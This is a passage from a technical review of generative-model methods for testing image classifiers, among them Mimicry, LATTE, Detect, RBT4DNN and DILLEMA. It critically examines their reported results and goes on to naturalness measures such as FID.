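Mimicry relies on how StyleGAN divides an image's features between layers. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) explain in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* that each layer first normalises its features, which removes the scale that the previous layer gave them. The layer then rescales and shifts them by amounts it computes from its own copy of the code *w*. Each copy therefore mainly affects its own layer.

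When Karras and colleagues copied the coarse layers from one face to another, this transferred the pose, the shape of the face and any glasses. The middle layers transferred smaller features, such as whether the eyes were open, and the fine layers mainly the colours. Mixing *w* gives smoother changes than mixing the original random code *z*. Karras and colleagues note that features absent from both end images can appear halfway between them, which they take as a sign that a latent space hasn't separated its features properly.

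Mimicry works as follows:

1. It draws a code w₀ for the class under test, and draws again if the classifier doesn't return that class.
2. It takes the class with the second-highest score as the rival, and draws a code w_g for it.
3. It chooses a weight κ between 0 and 1 for each layer, and computes that layer's new code as w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g.
4. It generates the image and runs the classifier on it.
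5. An evolutionary optimiser keeps the best sets of weights, changes them and repeats steps 3 and 4.

If the seed is a blue car and the rival is a white truck, a weight of 1 in the coarse layers and 0 in the fine ones should give something like a white car, which keeps its label. The opposite weights should give a blue truck, so the correct label would change to truck. The two images rank equally in Mimicry if the classifier's scores are equally balanced on both. A tester could restrict the mixing to the fine layers, which comes close to changing a single attribute such as colour. That would help little with digits, because a digit's class depends on its shape.

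The optimiser tries to minimise the imbalance between the score of the seed's class, p_s, and that of the rival, p_r:

|p_s − p_r| / (p_s + p_r)

Scores of 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02 / 0.94, or about 0.02. Scores of 0.11 and 0.09 are just as far apart but give 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.10. The formula therefore favours images where the two classes have nearly all of the score over images where the score is spread across many classes. If a third class reaches the second-highest score during the search, it becomes the new rival.

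A second objective rewards sets of weights that differ from earlier ones. With this objective, most of the final weights are close to 0 or 1, so Mimicry nearly swaps whole layers between the two images. The weights are more evenly spread when the objective is left out.

Neither objective asks for a wrong answer. Mimicry looks for ties, and its final image can fall on either side of the classifier's boundary.

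### Mimicry against Sinvad and DeepJanus

Weissl and colleagues compared the three generators on five data sets, allowing 15,000 classifier runs for each boundary image. For ImageNet they used ten classes of fish, sharks, rays and birds. They didn't test DeepJanus on the two photograph collections because its outlines can't represent photographs.

One of their measures is the escape ratio, the share of final images for which the seed's class is no longer among the classifier's top two. A high value means the search often ended at a boundary between two other classes. About 20 raters per data set also looked at ten images from each generator and selected every class they recognised, or none. The last three columns of the table give percentages from these ratings.

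| Data set | Generator | Escape ratio | Valid | Seed's class seen | Rival class seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 0 | 96.5 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 0.01 | 79.0 | 36.0 | 26.8 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 0.02 | 83.0 | 69.0 | 9.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mimicry | 0 | 94.4 | 41.7 | 28.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sinvad | 0.05 | 75.7 | 27.2 | 21.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepJanus | 0.13 | 81.6 | 26.6 | 20.7 |
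| SVHN | Mimicry | 0.01 | 86.5 | 24.0 | 32.5 |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 0.23 | 67.3 | 13.4 | 23.3 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0.28 | 79.0 | 32.8 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 0 | 80.3 | 47.0 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sinvad | 0.30 | 58.9 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 0.07 | 71.1 | 18.8 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 0.59 | 70.7 | 24.3 | 6.4 |

Mimicry is clearly better than Sinvad at reaching the boundary it aims for, with an escape ratio of 0.07 on ImageNet compared with Sinvad's 0.59. The ratio uses only the classifier's scores, so it doesn't measure whether people still see the seed's class in the edited image.

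Mimicry also produced valid images most often on every data set, though only by a small margin on ImageNet. The paper's claim that Mimicry preserves labels at a high rate is less well supported. Mimicry kept the label most often on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but DeepJanus did better on MNIST and SVHN, as did Sinvad on ImageNet. Weissl and colleagues attribute Sinvad's result to its tendency to blur a photograph without changing its content, which leaves the original class recognisable. Each figure is based on ten images, so one or two unusual ones could change it noticeably.

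The two columns on the right show where the classifier's boundary lies compared with people's. On MNIST, raters saw the seed's class and the rival almost equally often in Mimicry's images, so people were undecided where the classifier was, which is hardly a fault. On CIFAR-10, they saw the seed's class more than five times as often as the rival, although the search had driven the classifier towards a tie. Some of those images probably reveal mistakes. The CIFAR-10 classifier was also only 81 per cent accurate, compared with over 90 per cent for the MNIST classifier, so we would expect a wider gap between its boundary and people's.

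The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. Raters recognised one of the ten classes in about 71 per cent of cases, but the class they chose was usually neither the seed's nor the rival. Some of Mimicry's mixtures may have looked like a third animal. The ten classes included three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, which many people would confuse even in real photographs. The later HyNeA study used teddy bears and pizzas, which are easy to name, but Mimicry still kept the label in only 29 per cent of cases.

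Mimicry is much slower than Sinvad. For 15,000 classifier runs, Mimicry took 79 seconds on MNIST and 413 on ImageNet, while Sinvad took about 3 and 8 seconds, respectively.

### Truncation before mixing

A mixture of two unusual codes can be more unusual than either. Truncation counteracts this by pulling codes towards the average, more strongly at lower values of ψ. Merabishvili and colleagues truncate the code and use a simpler way of mixing. They choose a few rivals from the classifier's scores, then use binary search to find the mixing weight at which the prediction changes. If the image halfway to the rival still gets the seed's class, the search tries three quarters of the way, and otherwise one quarter. Ten steps locate a change to within about a thousandth of the path. If the prediction changes several times along the path, though, the search may not find the change closest to the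 seed.

The method keeps an image only if it is still similar to the truncated seed by two pixel-based measures. This limit, which Mimicry's search lacks, should make the seed's label somewhat more likely to stay correct for the edited image.

Two annotators saw each image with the name of its seed's class and judged whether it was a valid example of that class. The study calls the accepted images "human-validated", but the question tests whether the label was preserved. More of the truncated digits were accepted, presumably because a more typical 9 starts further from shapes that people find ambiguous.

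The paper also reports a "fault rate", which is the number of accepted images divided by the number of seeds the method tried to get 25 changed predictions. This rate depends on both how easily the classifier's prediction changes and how often the annotators accept the images, so it is not the classifier's error rate.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11 of 504 (2.2%) | 23 of 431 (5.3%) | 13 of 275 (4.7%) |
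| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 of 455 (4.4%) | 24 of 392 (6.1%) | 17 of 158 (10.7%) |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17 of 448 (3.8%) | 25 of 526 (4.8%) | 16 of 118 (13.5%) |
| Mixing, adaptive ψ | 15 of 161 (9.3%) | 22 of 169 (13.0%) | 13 of 255 (5.1%) |
| Truncation alone | 19 of 499 (3.8%) | 25 of 93 (26.8%) | 16 of 266 (6.0%) |

The adaptive method lowers ψ separately for each seed until the image is acceptable, so it can use seeds that the other settings would discard. On MNIST it needed 161 seeds, compared with 455 at ψ = 0.6. This saves computing time, but annotators' time depends on how many images they look at, not how many seeds were used. They accepted 15 of 25 images with the adaptive method and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6, so the adaptive method needs more of their time for each accepted image. Merabishvili and colleagues nevertheless describe the smaller number of seeds as reducing human effort.

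Truncation alone uses no rival and lowers ψ step by step until the classifier changes its answer. On Fashion-MNIST its fault rate was 26.8 per cent, twice the 13.0 per cent of the best mixing setting, and the annotators accepted all 25 of its images. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which says that mixing gives a higher fault rate than truncation alone, along with better validity and diversity. The paper's discussion also calls truncation alone the most efficient way to find faults. The best mixing setting had a higher fault rate on the other two data sets, but it was the adaptive one on MNIST and ψ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so testers would have to tune ψ for each data set.

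Raters accepted between 88 and 100 per cent of the Fashion-MNIST images from every method, which may be partly because the question named the class. The data set has separate classes for shirts, pullovers and coats, and someone who is told that a blurry garment is a shirt has little reason to object. In the Mimicry study, raters had to pick the class themselves, and they recognised the seed's class in only 42 per cent of Mimicry's Fashion-MNIST images. The similarity limits probably explain part of this difference, but asking people to name the class is a stricter check.

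### LATTE: one step towards another image

LATTE, the generator of Duan and colleagues, doesn't search at all. It encodes the seed, picks another class at random, and encodes a random real image from that class, which it calls the anchor. It then moves the seed's code *z* part of the way towards the anchor's code *z_a*:

z′ = z + (E / 10)(z_a − z)

The default is E = 3, which moves the image three tenths of the way to the anchor. Duan and colleagues found that the number of failures began to level off at E = 3 or 4, and that beyond E = 5 the images looked increasingly like the anchor. The method doesn't use the classifier to choose the direction or length of the step.

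The next step is vector quantisation, which is part of LATTE's generative model, the VQ-VAE. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced this model. For photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, their encoder produces a grid of 32 by 32 vectors. The model replaces each vector *v* with the nearest of 512 learned vectors, called codewords:

k = argmin_j ‖v − e_j‖

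Here e_j is the *j*-th codeword, and *k* is the index of the codeword closest to *v*. The decoder turns the resulting grid of codewords into an image.

Suppose that, at one position in the grid, the seed's vector lies exactly on codeword A and the anchor's on codeword B. A point three tenths of the way from A to B is closer to A than to B, so it snaps back to A and nothing changes there, unless a third codeword, C, is closer still. In that case the position switches to C, which neither image had there. A small step can therefore leave most of the picture unchanged but alter a few parts abruptly.

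Snapping to codewords ensures that the decoder receives familiar codewords, but not that they form a familiar combination, just as a string of ordinary letters need not be a word. Duan and colleagues' argument that snapping keeps the images on or near the surface of real data is therefore only partly true. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a second network to learn which combinations occur in real images, and sampled new images from it. LATTE's procedure has no such step. Snapping doesn't protect the label either, because the codewords that make up a 4 are as valid as those that make up a 9.

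### What LATTE's failure counts measure

Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with Sinvad and Mimicry on six classifiers, starting from 100 seeds that the classifier had labelled correctly. Each cell for a generator gives the number of failures, then the running time.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Sinvad | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 99.04% | 322; 11.8 s | 2,451; 38.3 s | 2,982; 8.7 s |
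| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 98.67% | 298; 11.4 s | 2,314; 39.4 s | 2,875; 8.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89.43% | 684; 13.5 s | 4,287; 41.8 s | 5,513; 9.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 88.31% | 612; 13.1 s | 4,062; 39.2 s | 4,802; 9.1 s |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 74.22% | 942; 68.4 s | 5,614; 214.3 s | 6,137; 53.7 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 76.19% | 815; 72.3 s | 5,429; 198.4 s | 6,284; 51.3 s |

The budget was 10,000 tests per seed, or a million per classifier. But the running times are for 10,000 tests, and the paper doesn't state which total the failure counts refer to. LeNet-4's 2,982 failures would be 0.3 per cent of a million tests or 30 per cent of 10,000.

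In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues ran 10,000 tests in total, using seeds on which LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 gave the same answer. The two networks disagreed on 2,756 of the tests. At least one network must have changed its answer in each of these, so one of the two changed its answer on at least 1,378 tests, or 14 per cent. That is far above 0.3 per cent, so the counts in the table are almost certainly averages per 10,000 tests. They still aren't entirely consistent, since the paper elsewhere gives over 4,300 failures for LeNet-5 at the same setting.

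LATTE found 9 to 29 per cent more failures than Mimicry and was about four times as fast. It can generate and classify images in large batches because no test depends on the result of an earlier one. Counting failures puts Mimicry at a disadvantage, because it looks for images on the boundary between two classes, and those that land just on the seed's side don't count as failures. Each tool also used its own generative model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they choose a direction.

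In the experiment with two classifiers, LATTE produced more disagreements than CIT4DNN, with 2,756 against 718 on MNIST and 4,991 against 2,463 on SVHN. But two good classifiers might reasonably disagree about an image partway between two classes. Wei and colleagues made two classifiers disagree as one way to produce digits that people disagreed about.

When LATTE tests a single classifier, it counts every change from the prediction on the original seed as a failure, and nobody checked the labels of the images. Some of these changes may not come from the step, because encoding and decoding an image can change a classifier's prediction on its own. This happened with most of the teddy bear pictures that Maryam and colleagues passed through a VAE. Duan and colleagues tried steps from E = 1 to E = 5, but not E = 0, which would have shown how many failures the VQ-VAE causes alone. This matters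 most for ImageNet, where over 60 per cent of the tests failed.

Duan and colleagues defend this criterion as a measure of how stable the classifier's decisions are. This is reasonable only if the image's meaning stays the same. As support, they report that LATTE's images stay closer to their seeds in an embedding space than Sinvad's and Mimicry's do.

That would be a good defence if people had confirmed that the meaning stayed the same. Without that check, correct changes count as failures along with incorrect ones. A program that always answered "9" would be rated perfectly stable, while a classifier that agreed with people on every image would "fail" whenever a step turned a 9 into a 4.

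The results give some reason to worry about this. On all three data sets, the more accurate of the two classifiers had more failures. The differences on MNIST and ImageNet are small enough to be chance, but on CIFAR-10 the better classifier had 711 more failures per 10,000 tests, about four times the variation between runs. The two networks differ in many ways besides accuracy, so this doesn't prove that the extra changes were correct, but it does make the failure count a poor basis for choosing between classifiers.

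LATTE is more useful as a fast source of images for people to check. Checking the 2,982 images from LeNet-4 would take about 85 minutes at the 1.7 seconds per image that Byun and colleagues measured. The 30 seconds that LATTE saves over Mimicry hardly matter by comparison, so a slower generator that kept the label more often would be the better choice.

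## Changing one attribute at a time

A generator can also keep the label correct by changing only attributes that the label doesn't depend on. If the task is to decide whether a person wears glasses, a change to the eyebrows should never affect the right answer, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. This argument doesn't apply to methods that move a seed towards a rival class, because they change whatever distinguishes the two classes. It also requires that the edit changed the eyebrows and left the glasses alone.

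### Relevant, irrelevant and spurious features

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, turn this idea into a test generator called Detect. By a feature they mean something that a person can interpret and that the generative model can change in a controlled way. Let *x* and *x′* be two images that differ only in one feature, and let *O* again be the label that a careful person would give:

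- The feature is *task-relevant* if O(x) ≠ O(x′) for at least one such pair.
- It is *task-irrelevant* if O(x) = O(x′) for every such pair.
- It is *spurious* if it is task-irrelevant and |F_t(x′) − F_t(x)| > τ for at least one pair.

Here F_t is the classifier's raw score for class *t*, and τ is a threshold that the tester sets. For the glasses task, the presence of glasses is relevant. Eyebrow shape is irrelevant, and it is also spurious if changing it moves the "glasses" score by more than τ.

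A classifier that detects glasses should change its answer when an edit removes the glasses, but not when an edit changes the eyebrows. In examples from Chen and colleagues, changes to irrelevant features such as the eyebrows lowered the classifier's score, and some changed its answer.

Spurious features show what a classifier responds to, but only some of them lead to true failures. In the experiments, τ was 40 per cent of the seed's score. If a two-class classifier gives a face a raw score of 10 for glasses, a feature that lowers the score to 6 counts as spurious, even though the probability only drops from 99.995 to 99.75 per cent and the classifier's answer doesn't change.

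### How Detect works

Detect uses StyleGAN2, a later version of the generator behind Mimicry. The style channels are the amounts by which StyleGAN's layers adjust their features, and the full-size face model has 9,088 of them. Mimicry mixes whole layers of two images, while Detect changes one channel of one image at a time:

1. It draws a random code, computes the style channels, generates the image and runs the classifier on it.
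2. It estimates how strongly each channel affects the classifier's score. The gradient gives this for all channels at once, but requires access to the inside of the classifier. Without that access, Detect changes each channel *c* by a small amount Δ and computes (new score − old score) / Δ, which takes one classifier run per channel.
3. It keeps the 15 most sensitive channels in each coarse or middle layer and the top five in each fine layer.
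4. It pushes each of these channels by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence. If the score falls by more than τ, the channel is influential.
5. It shows a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) the original image, the edited one and a mask of the difference. The model judges whether the relevant attribute changed, and a majority vote over several images decides whether the channel is relevant or spurious.
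6. It searches again along the relevant channels, adjusting the size of the push until the classifier only just changes its answer. The vision-language model then labels these images. Images from spurious channels keep the seed's label.

The published prompt for step 5 covers only whether glasses appeared or disappeared, and includes an instruction to ignore changes in lighting or colour. The names that Chen and colleagues give to some spurious channels, such as "eyebrow height", therefore can't have come from the model's answers.

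On 50 faces, the gradient method took 5.5 seconds per face. Averaging the gradient over ten noisy copies took 5.8 seconds and found slightly more influential channels. Changing the channels one by one took 139.5 seconds, and pushing the channels it selected lowered the score by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.58 for the averaged gradient. This gap is surprising because both methods estimate the same slope, but Δ may have been a poor size. Testers who can't see inside the classifier are left with the one-by-one method, which is slower and much less effective.

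### How separate the channels are

Chen and colleagues chose style channels for their higher disentanglement score, 0.75 compared with 0.54 for the intermediate code *w*. A score of 1 would mean that each number in the code carries information about at most one attribute. Both scores come from *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020), in which Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman generated 500,000 faces, used classifiers to rate them for attributes such as smiling and grey hair, and measured how well each number in the code predicted each attribute.

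The channels scored 0.75 in the first comparison but 0.63 in a second with different images. For each attribute, Wu and colleagues used only faces with scores in the top or bottom 2 per cent, so the result describes clear cases, whereas a test generator searches for borderline ones. The classifiers that supplied the attributes also relied on shortcuts. For example, a lipstick detector could miss lipstick on a man's face.

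Wu and colleagues looked for single channels that control one attribute and found them for 16 of 26 attributes, but found none for "young", "chubby" or brown hair, among others. They found four channels for glasses, but still listed gender, wrinkles and beards as related attributes. Which attributes can be separated also depends on the generator's training data. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) reports that smiling and gender are uncorrelated in one collection of faces and entangled in another.

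Faces may be unusually easy to edit one attribute at a time. About 31 per cent of the face model's channels (leaving out those that only control colour) consistently affected one region, such as the hair or mouth. The share was 15 per cent for cars and 8 per cent for bedrooms.

Chen and colleagues accept that the channels are only partly separate. If an edit clearly changes the relevant attribute and slightly changes something else, they count it as relevant and ignore the side effect. For example, removing glasses may also alter the shading around the eyes or the shape of the eyebrows. This rule makes Detect less likely to report a shortcut by mistake, but it can also hide a real one. If the classifier reacted only to the eyebrows, the edit would still count as evidence that it uses the glasses.

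### Detect against Mimicry

The four tasks in the experiments were detecting glasses, classifying gender, detecting cars and identifying 78 dog breeds. For cars and dogs, Chen and colleagues used a simplified Detect that skips the relevance check and searches all sensitive channels for a change in the classifier's answer. They compared both versions with Mimicry on 50 seeds per task. In the table, similarity to the seed is at most 1, for identical images, and a smaller boundary distance means the image is closer to the classifier's decision boundary.

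| Task | Generator | Seconds | Similarity to seed | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Detect | 1.3 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Glasses | Simplified Detect | 1.3 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Glasses | Mimicry | 96.8 | 0.42 | 3.00 |
| Gender | Detect | 1.3 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Gender | Simplified Detect | 3.8 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gender | Mimicry | 96.3 | 0.42 | 1.87 |
| Cars | Simplified Detect | 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
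| Cars | Mimicry | 51.0 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Dogs | Simplified Detect | 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Dogs | Mimicry | 12.3 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Detect changes the image much less than Mimicry and is faster. Its times seem to leave out the 5.8 seconds needed to find sensitive channels. Including that time makes little difference for faces, but brings the total for dogs to 9.5 seconds, not far below Mimicry's 12.3. Changing single channels works best for a small, local attribute such as glasses. For gender, which involves the whole face, the full version of Detect ended further from the boundary than Mimicry.

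Similarity to the seed is weak evidence that the label is still correct. Removing a pair of glasses leaves most of the face unchanged but reverses the correct label for a glasses classifier. Nobody rated the labels in this comparison. For cars, Chen and colleagues treated every feature as irrelevant to the label because the generator produces only cars, which is reasonable as long as the result is still recognisable as a car. For dogs, they skipped the relevance check because vision-language models can't reliably identify breeds. But changing a single channel that affects the ears or coat could turn a dog into another breed, so the dog results have the same label problem as any other latent search.

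An online study compared the vision-language models' judgments with those of 69 participants, who answered 1,069 questions about whether an edit had changed the relevant attribute and what label the edited image should have. All but one of the models agreed well with people on the label. Judging what an edit had changed was harder. The study supports using such a model to label images for glasses, but it doesn't measure how many of Detect's apparent failures people would confirm.

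A retraining experiment suggests that few of the boundary images had exposed a mistake by the glasses classifier. Chen and colleagues retrained the classifier's last layer on a mixture of 80 per cent original photographs and 20 per cent images from Detect. Accuracy on the original test set stayed at 99.7 per cent, and accuracy on boundary images held back from the retraining rose from 93.5 to 100 per cent. The vision-language model had supplied the labels for those boundary images, and the classifier already agreed with most of them before retraining. When an edit adds or removes glasses, the classifier is usually correct to change its answer.

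### How many images show that a feature is irrelevant

A single pair of images with different labels proves that a feature is relevant, but no number of pairs can prove that it is irrelevant. Suppose a tester tries a channel on *n* randomly chosen faces and the glasses stay in place every time. With 95 per cent confidence, the share of faces on which the channel would change the label is then at most

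1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 63 per cent for three faces, 26 per cent for ten and 3 per cent for a hundred.

Detect's samples are relatively small. Chen and colleagues looked for spurious features in two classifiers that detect glasses: ResNet50, a convolutional network trained in full on the task, and SWAG, a transformer in which they trained only the last layers. They started from 88 faces and kept the channels that influenced the classifier on more than one face. This left 415 influential images for 94 channels with ResNet50 and 168 for 60 channels with SWAG, averages of 4.4 and 2.8 images per channel.

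The majority vote loosens the definition further. A channel that removes the glasses from two faces out of five counts as spurious because two is not a majority, although under the definition one such face is enough to make the channel relevant. Detect then labels all five images "glasses", including the two that no longer show any.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.70% | 99.17% |
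| Channels kept | 94 | 60 |
| Channels counted as relevant | 68 | 39 |
| Channels counted as spurious | 36 | 56 |
| Relevant share, as published | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Images with a relevant change | 329 of 415 | 55 of 168 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 relies more on relevant features than SWAG does, even though both are very accurate. But the paper counts 94 channels for ResNet50 and 60 for SWAG, while the relevant and spurious channels add up to 104 and 95, so at least 10 and 35 channels seem to be in both groups. The paper defines a channel as relevant if it ever changes the label. By that definition, 68 of 94 channels (72 per cent) are relevant for ResNet50 and 39 of 60 (65 per cent) for SWAG, so the two classifiers hardly differ. The gap remains if we count images instead of channels, at 79 per cent for ResNet50 and 33 per cent for SWAG.

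The spurious features are more informative than the ratio. ResNet50 responded to clothing, the style of the frames and the height of the eyebrows, while SWAG responded to the width of the face and the lighting. A tester could follow up any of these with new photographs. For comparison, Chen and colleagues tried SpRAy, an older method that groups heatmaps of the pixels behind a classifier's answers. Its heatmaps kept highlighting the area around the glasses, so they couldn't show whether the classifier was using the glasses or something next to them.

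### Grouping failures by what they share

Detect traces failures to single channels. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) look for properties that many failures share. They trained a class-conditioned VAE on 39,209 photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Its 16-number latent code can describe brightness, size and blur instead of the kind of sign.

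The search picks a class and a random code, then takes 20 small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's error. It can change each number in the code by at most 0.5 and never changes the class input. It produced 86,000 tests in about seven minutes. The classifier mislabelled 76 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent of images made from random codes. A more accurate classifier mislabelled 44 and 2 per cent, respectively.

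Each test's label is the class that the search requested, and Speth and colleagues report no human check of it. The failure rate ranged from 2.6 per cent for "No Entry", which had 1,110 training images, to 99.9 per cent for "Bicycles Crossing", which had 270. Speth and colleagues point to the distinctive design of signs such as "No Entry", and note that classes with little training data tended to fail more often. But the VAE learned from the same photographs, so it may also produce poor images of the rarer signs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the VAE's images were so blurred that Speth and colleagues didn't test a classifier.

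After the search, the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN looks for dense groups among the codes of the failed tests and leaves out isolated ones. Because the class isn't part of the code, a group should correspond to a visual attribute such as a bright background. The decoder can turn the centre of the group into an image for a person to inspect. Grouping the failures could also save labelling time, since a person who finds the centre and a few members unreadable can discard the whole group.

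To test the method, Speth and colleagues deliberately mislabelled about a tenth of the training images, choosing those with bright edges, and trained a new classifier. Its failures on "No Passing" signs included a group of 385 codes whose centre was only 0.41 from the average code of bright-edged images, where distance is the largest difference in any of the 16 numbers in a code. For the original classifier, every group was more than 1.09 away. The decoded centre of the 385-code group showed a sign with bright surroundings.

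This was a favourable test, since Speth and colleagues chose brightness partly because the VAE already represented it and the original classifiers' failures had formed groups by brightness. A fault that the latent code can't describe would never appear as a group.

### Describing the image in words

A tester can also write down what the image must show and have a text-to-image model generate it. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from requirements of the form "if the image shows this, the system must do that". For example, if a person wears glasses and has brown hair, the classifier must output "glasses". This requirement makes it explicit that hair colour doesn't matter, whereas Detect has to infer that from samples.

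Mozumder and colleagues first use automatic tools to label the training images with the terms in the requirements. For each requirement, they select the images that meet its condition and use them to fine-tune FLUX.1-dev, a large open image generator. The fine-tuned model then generates new images with the condition as its prompt. There is no seed image, so the expected answer comes from the requirement. That answer can be quite loose. For an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, any of ImageNet's 59 bird classes counts as correct.

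Separate classifiers judged that 91.9 per cent of the images met their conditions, averaged over 19 requirements. For the ten cases with the most failures, Mozumder and colleagues also inspected 30 failed tests each, and they report false-positive rates below 11.5 per cent. However, they calculate this rate as

(share of tests that failed) × (share of failures that don't meet the condition)

The false-positive rate is a share of all tests, so the share of failures that are false can be much higher. One requirement was that a car must accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is within ten metres ahead in its lane. The false-positive rate was 11.3 per cent, but all 30 failures that Mozumder and colleagues inspected showed a vehicle close ahead, so the driving system had been right not to accelerate. They suspected that the generator had not learned the distance properly, so they removed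 training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned it again. Only one of 1,000 new tests then failed, and its image didn't meet the requirement's conditions either.

A test can also fail because the requirement is badly worded. Another requirement was that the car should slow down when a red or yellow light controls its lane. The images in the failed tests did show a red light, but it was far down the road. Adding a distance to the requirement would correct all such tests at once, which is an advantage over labelling images one by one. In the ImageNet tests, some insect images showed a moth on a daisy, and the classifiers labelled them "daisy", which broke the requirement but was hardly a mistake.

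Text can guide edits to real photographs as well. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to caption a labelled photograph. A language model then picks details that can change without affecting the label and rewrites the caption, and a diffusion model generates an image from the new caption while following the edges of the original picture. For example, a yellow bird on a twig becomes blue or red. Whether such a change preserves the label depends on the list of classes. The new colour doesn't matter if the class is "bird", but ImageNet distinguishes species, and a blue goldfinch is no longer clearly a goldfinch.

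Baresi and colleagues call an edited image valid if it keeps its label. They had five people judge each image and required at least four to agree. Of 300 edited photographs chosen at random, 299 were valid. Of 100 that the classifier ResNet18 had misclassified, 82.7 per cent were valid. The lower figure is the one that matters to testers, because they look only at the failures.

The two figures are inconsistent. ResNet18 misclassified 53 per cent of the edited photographs. If 17.3 per cent of the misclassified photographs had lost their label, then at least 9 per cent of all edited photographs had, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 of them instead of one. Baresi and colleagues mention that they used two types of question, so raters may have applied a stricter standard to the misclassified images.

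Even 82.7 per cent is high for apparent failures, probably because DILLEMA, like CIT4DNN, doesn't use the classifier's scores to choose its edits. ResNet18 misclassified all five edited versions of a third of the photographs, so redrawing the image may cause some failures on its own, as with LATTE.

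## Measuring naturalness in an embedding space

People can't look at every generated image, so most studies also use a program to estimate how natural the images are. The simplest method is to compare pixels, but it often ranks images wrongly. Recent studies mostly compare embeddings, the vectors that a separate pretrained network assigns to images.

A tester may want to know whether a set of tests resembles the data as a whole, whether a single image lies near real images, or how far an image has moved from its seed. Each question needs its own measure, and the results can differ. For example, a 9 edited into a perfect 4 lies near real digits but far from its seed.

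### Why pixel distance fails

Moving a white 3 on a black background one pixel to the right changes pixels along both sides of every upright stroke, perhaps 50 in all. Adding two short strokes to close the gaps on the left turns the 3 into an 8 and may change only 15 pixels. If each changed pixel flips between 0 and 1, the distance from the original image is √50 (about 7.1) for the harmless shift and √15 (about 3.9) for the 8, so any distance limit that allows the shift also allows the 8.

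Yuan and colleagues give a similar example in their paper on DeepWalk. They erase most of the stroke in one copy of a handwritten 1, and rotate and rescale the digit in another. The second copy is still a good 1, but it has more changed pixels than the first.

Stricter pixel limits don't solve the problem. Merabishvili and colleagues screened their images with a pixel distance and with SSIM, which compares patterns of brightness in small windows and gives identical images a score of 1. They set the SSIM threshold at 0.95, but annotators rejected more than half of the untruncated MNIST images that passed. Some of the seeds may have been unreadable before the edit, and comparing an edited image with its seed can't reveal that.

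### What an embedding adds

The network that computes embeddings is also called an encoder, but it is separate from the encoder in a generative model, and no decoder turns its vectors back into images. Three such networks are common:

- Inception-v3 learned to classify ImageNet photographs and gives each image 2,048 numbers.
- DINOv2 learned from photographs without any labels. Its base version summarises an image in 768 numbers.
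- CLIP learned to match images with their captions.

A network that recognises a pizza anywhere in a photograph must respond similarly when the pizza moves by a pixel. Its embeddings therefore change little when the image shifts slightly and more when the content changes, whereas pixel distance does the opposite.

According to *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026), the result depends strongly on which features the encoder has learned, and researchers simply assume that features learned for other tasks are suitable for measuring realism. The assumption is weakest for handwritten digits, because these encoders learned mainly from photographs. An encoder may also share the classifier's weaknesses. If both learned from ImageNet labels, an image that misleads the classifier may also get a misleading embedding.

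### Comparing a set of tests with the data

The standard measure for a whole set is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It embeds the real and the generated images with Inception-v3, then calculates the mean μ of each set and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where *r* stands for real, *g* for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the embedding had only one number, with standard deviation σ, the formula would reduce to

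(μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The distance is then 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, describe the distance as the smallest average squared move that turns one normal distribution into the other. In the example, each value *x* moves to 0.5 + 1.2*x*, so a value of 0 moves by 0.5 and a value of 1 by 0.7. The average squared move across the whole distribution is 0.29.

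FID treats both sets of embeddings as normal distributions, so it compares only their means and covariances. For example, a set with half its values at −1 and half at 1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its distance from standard normal data is zero, even though it has no values near 0, where normal data are densest. FID also describes only the set as a whole, as *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) stresses. A set with a good FID can still contain some broken images.

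### Small sets look unnatural

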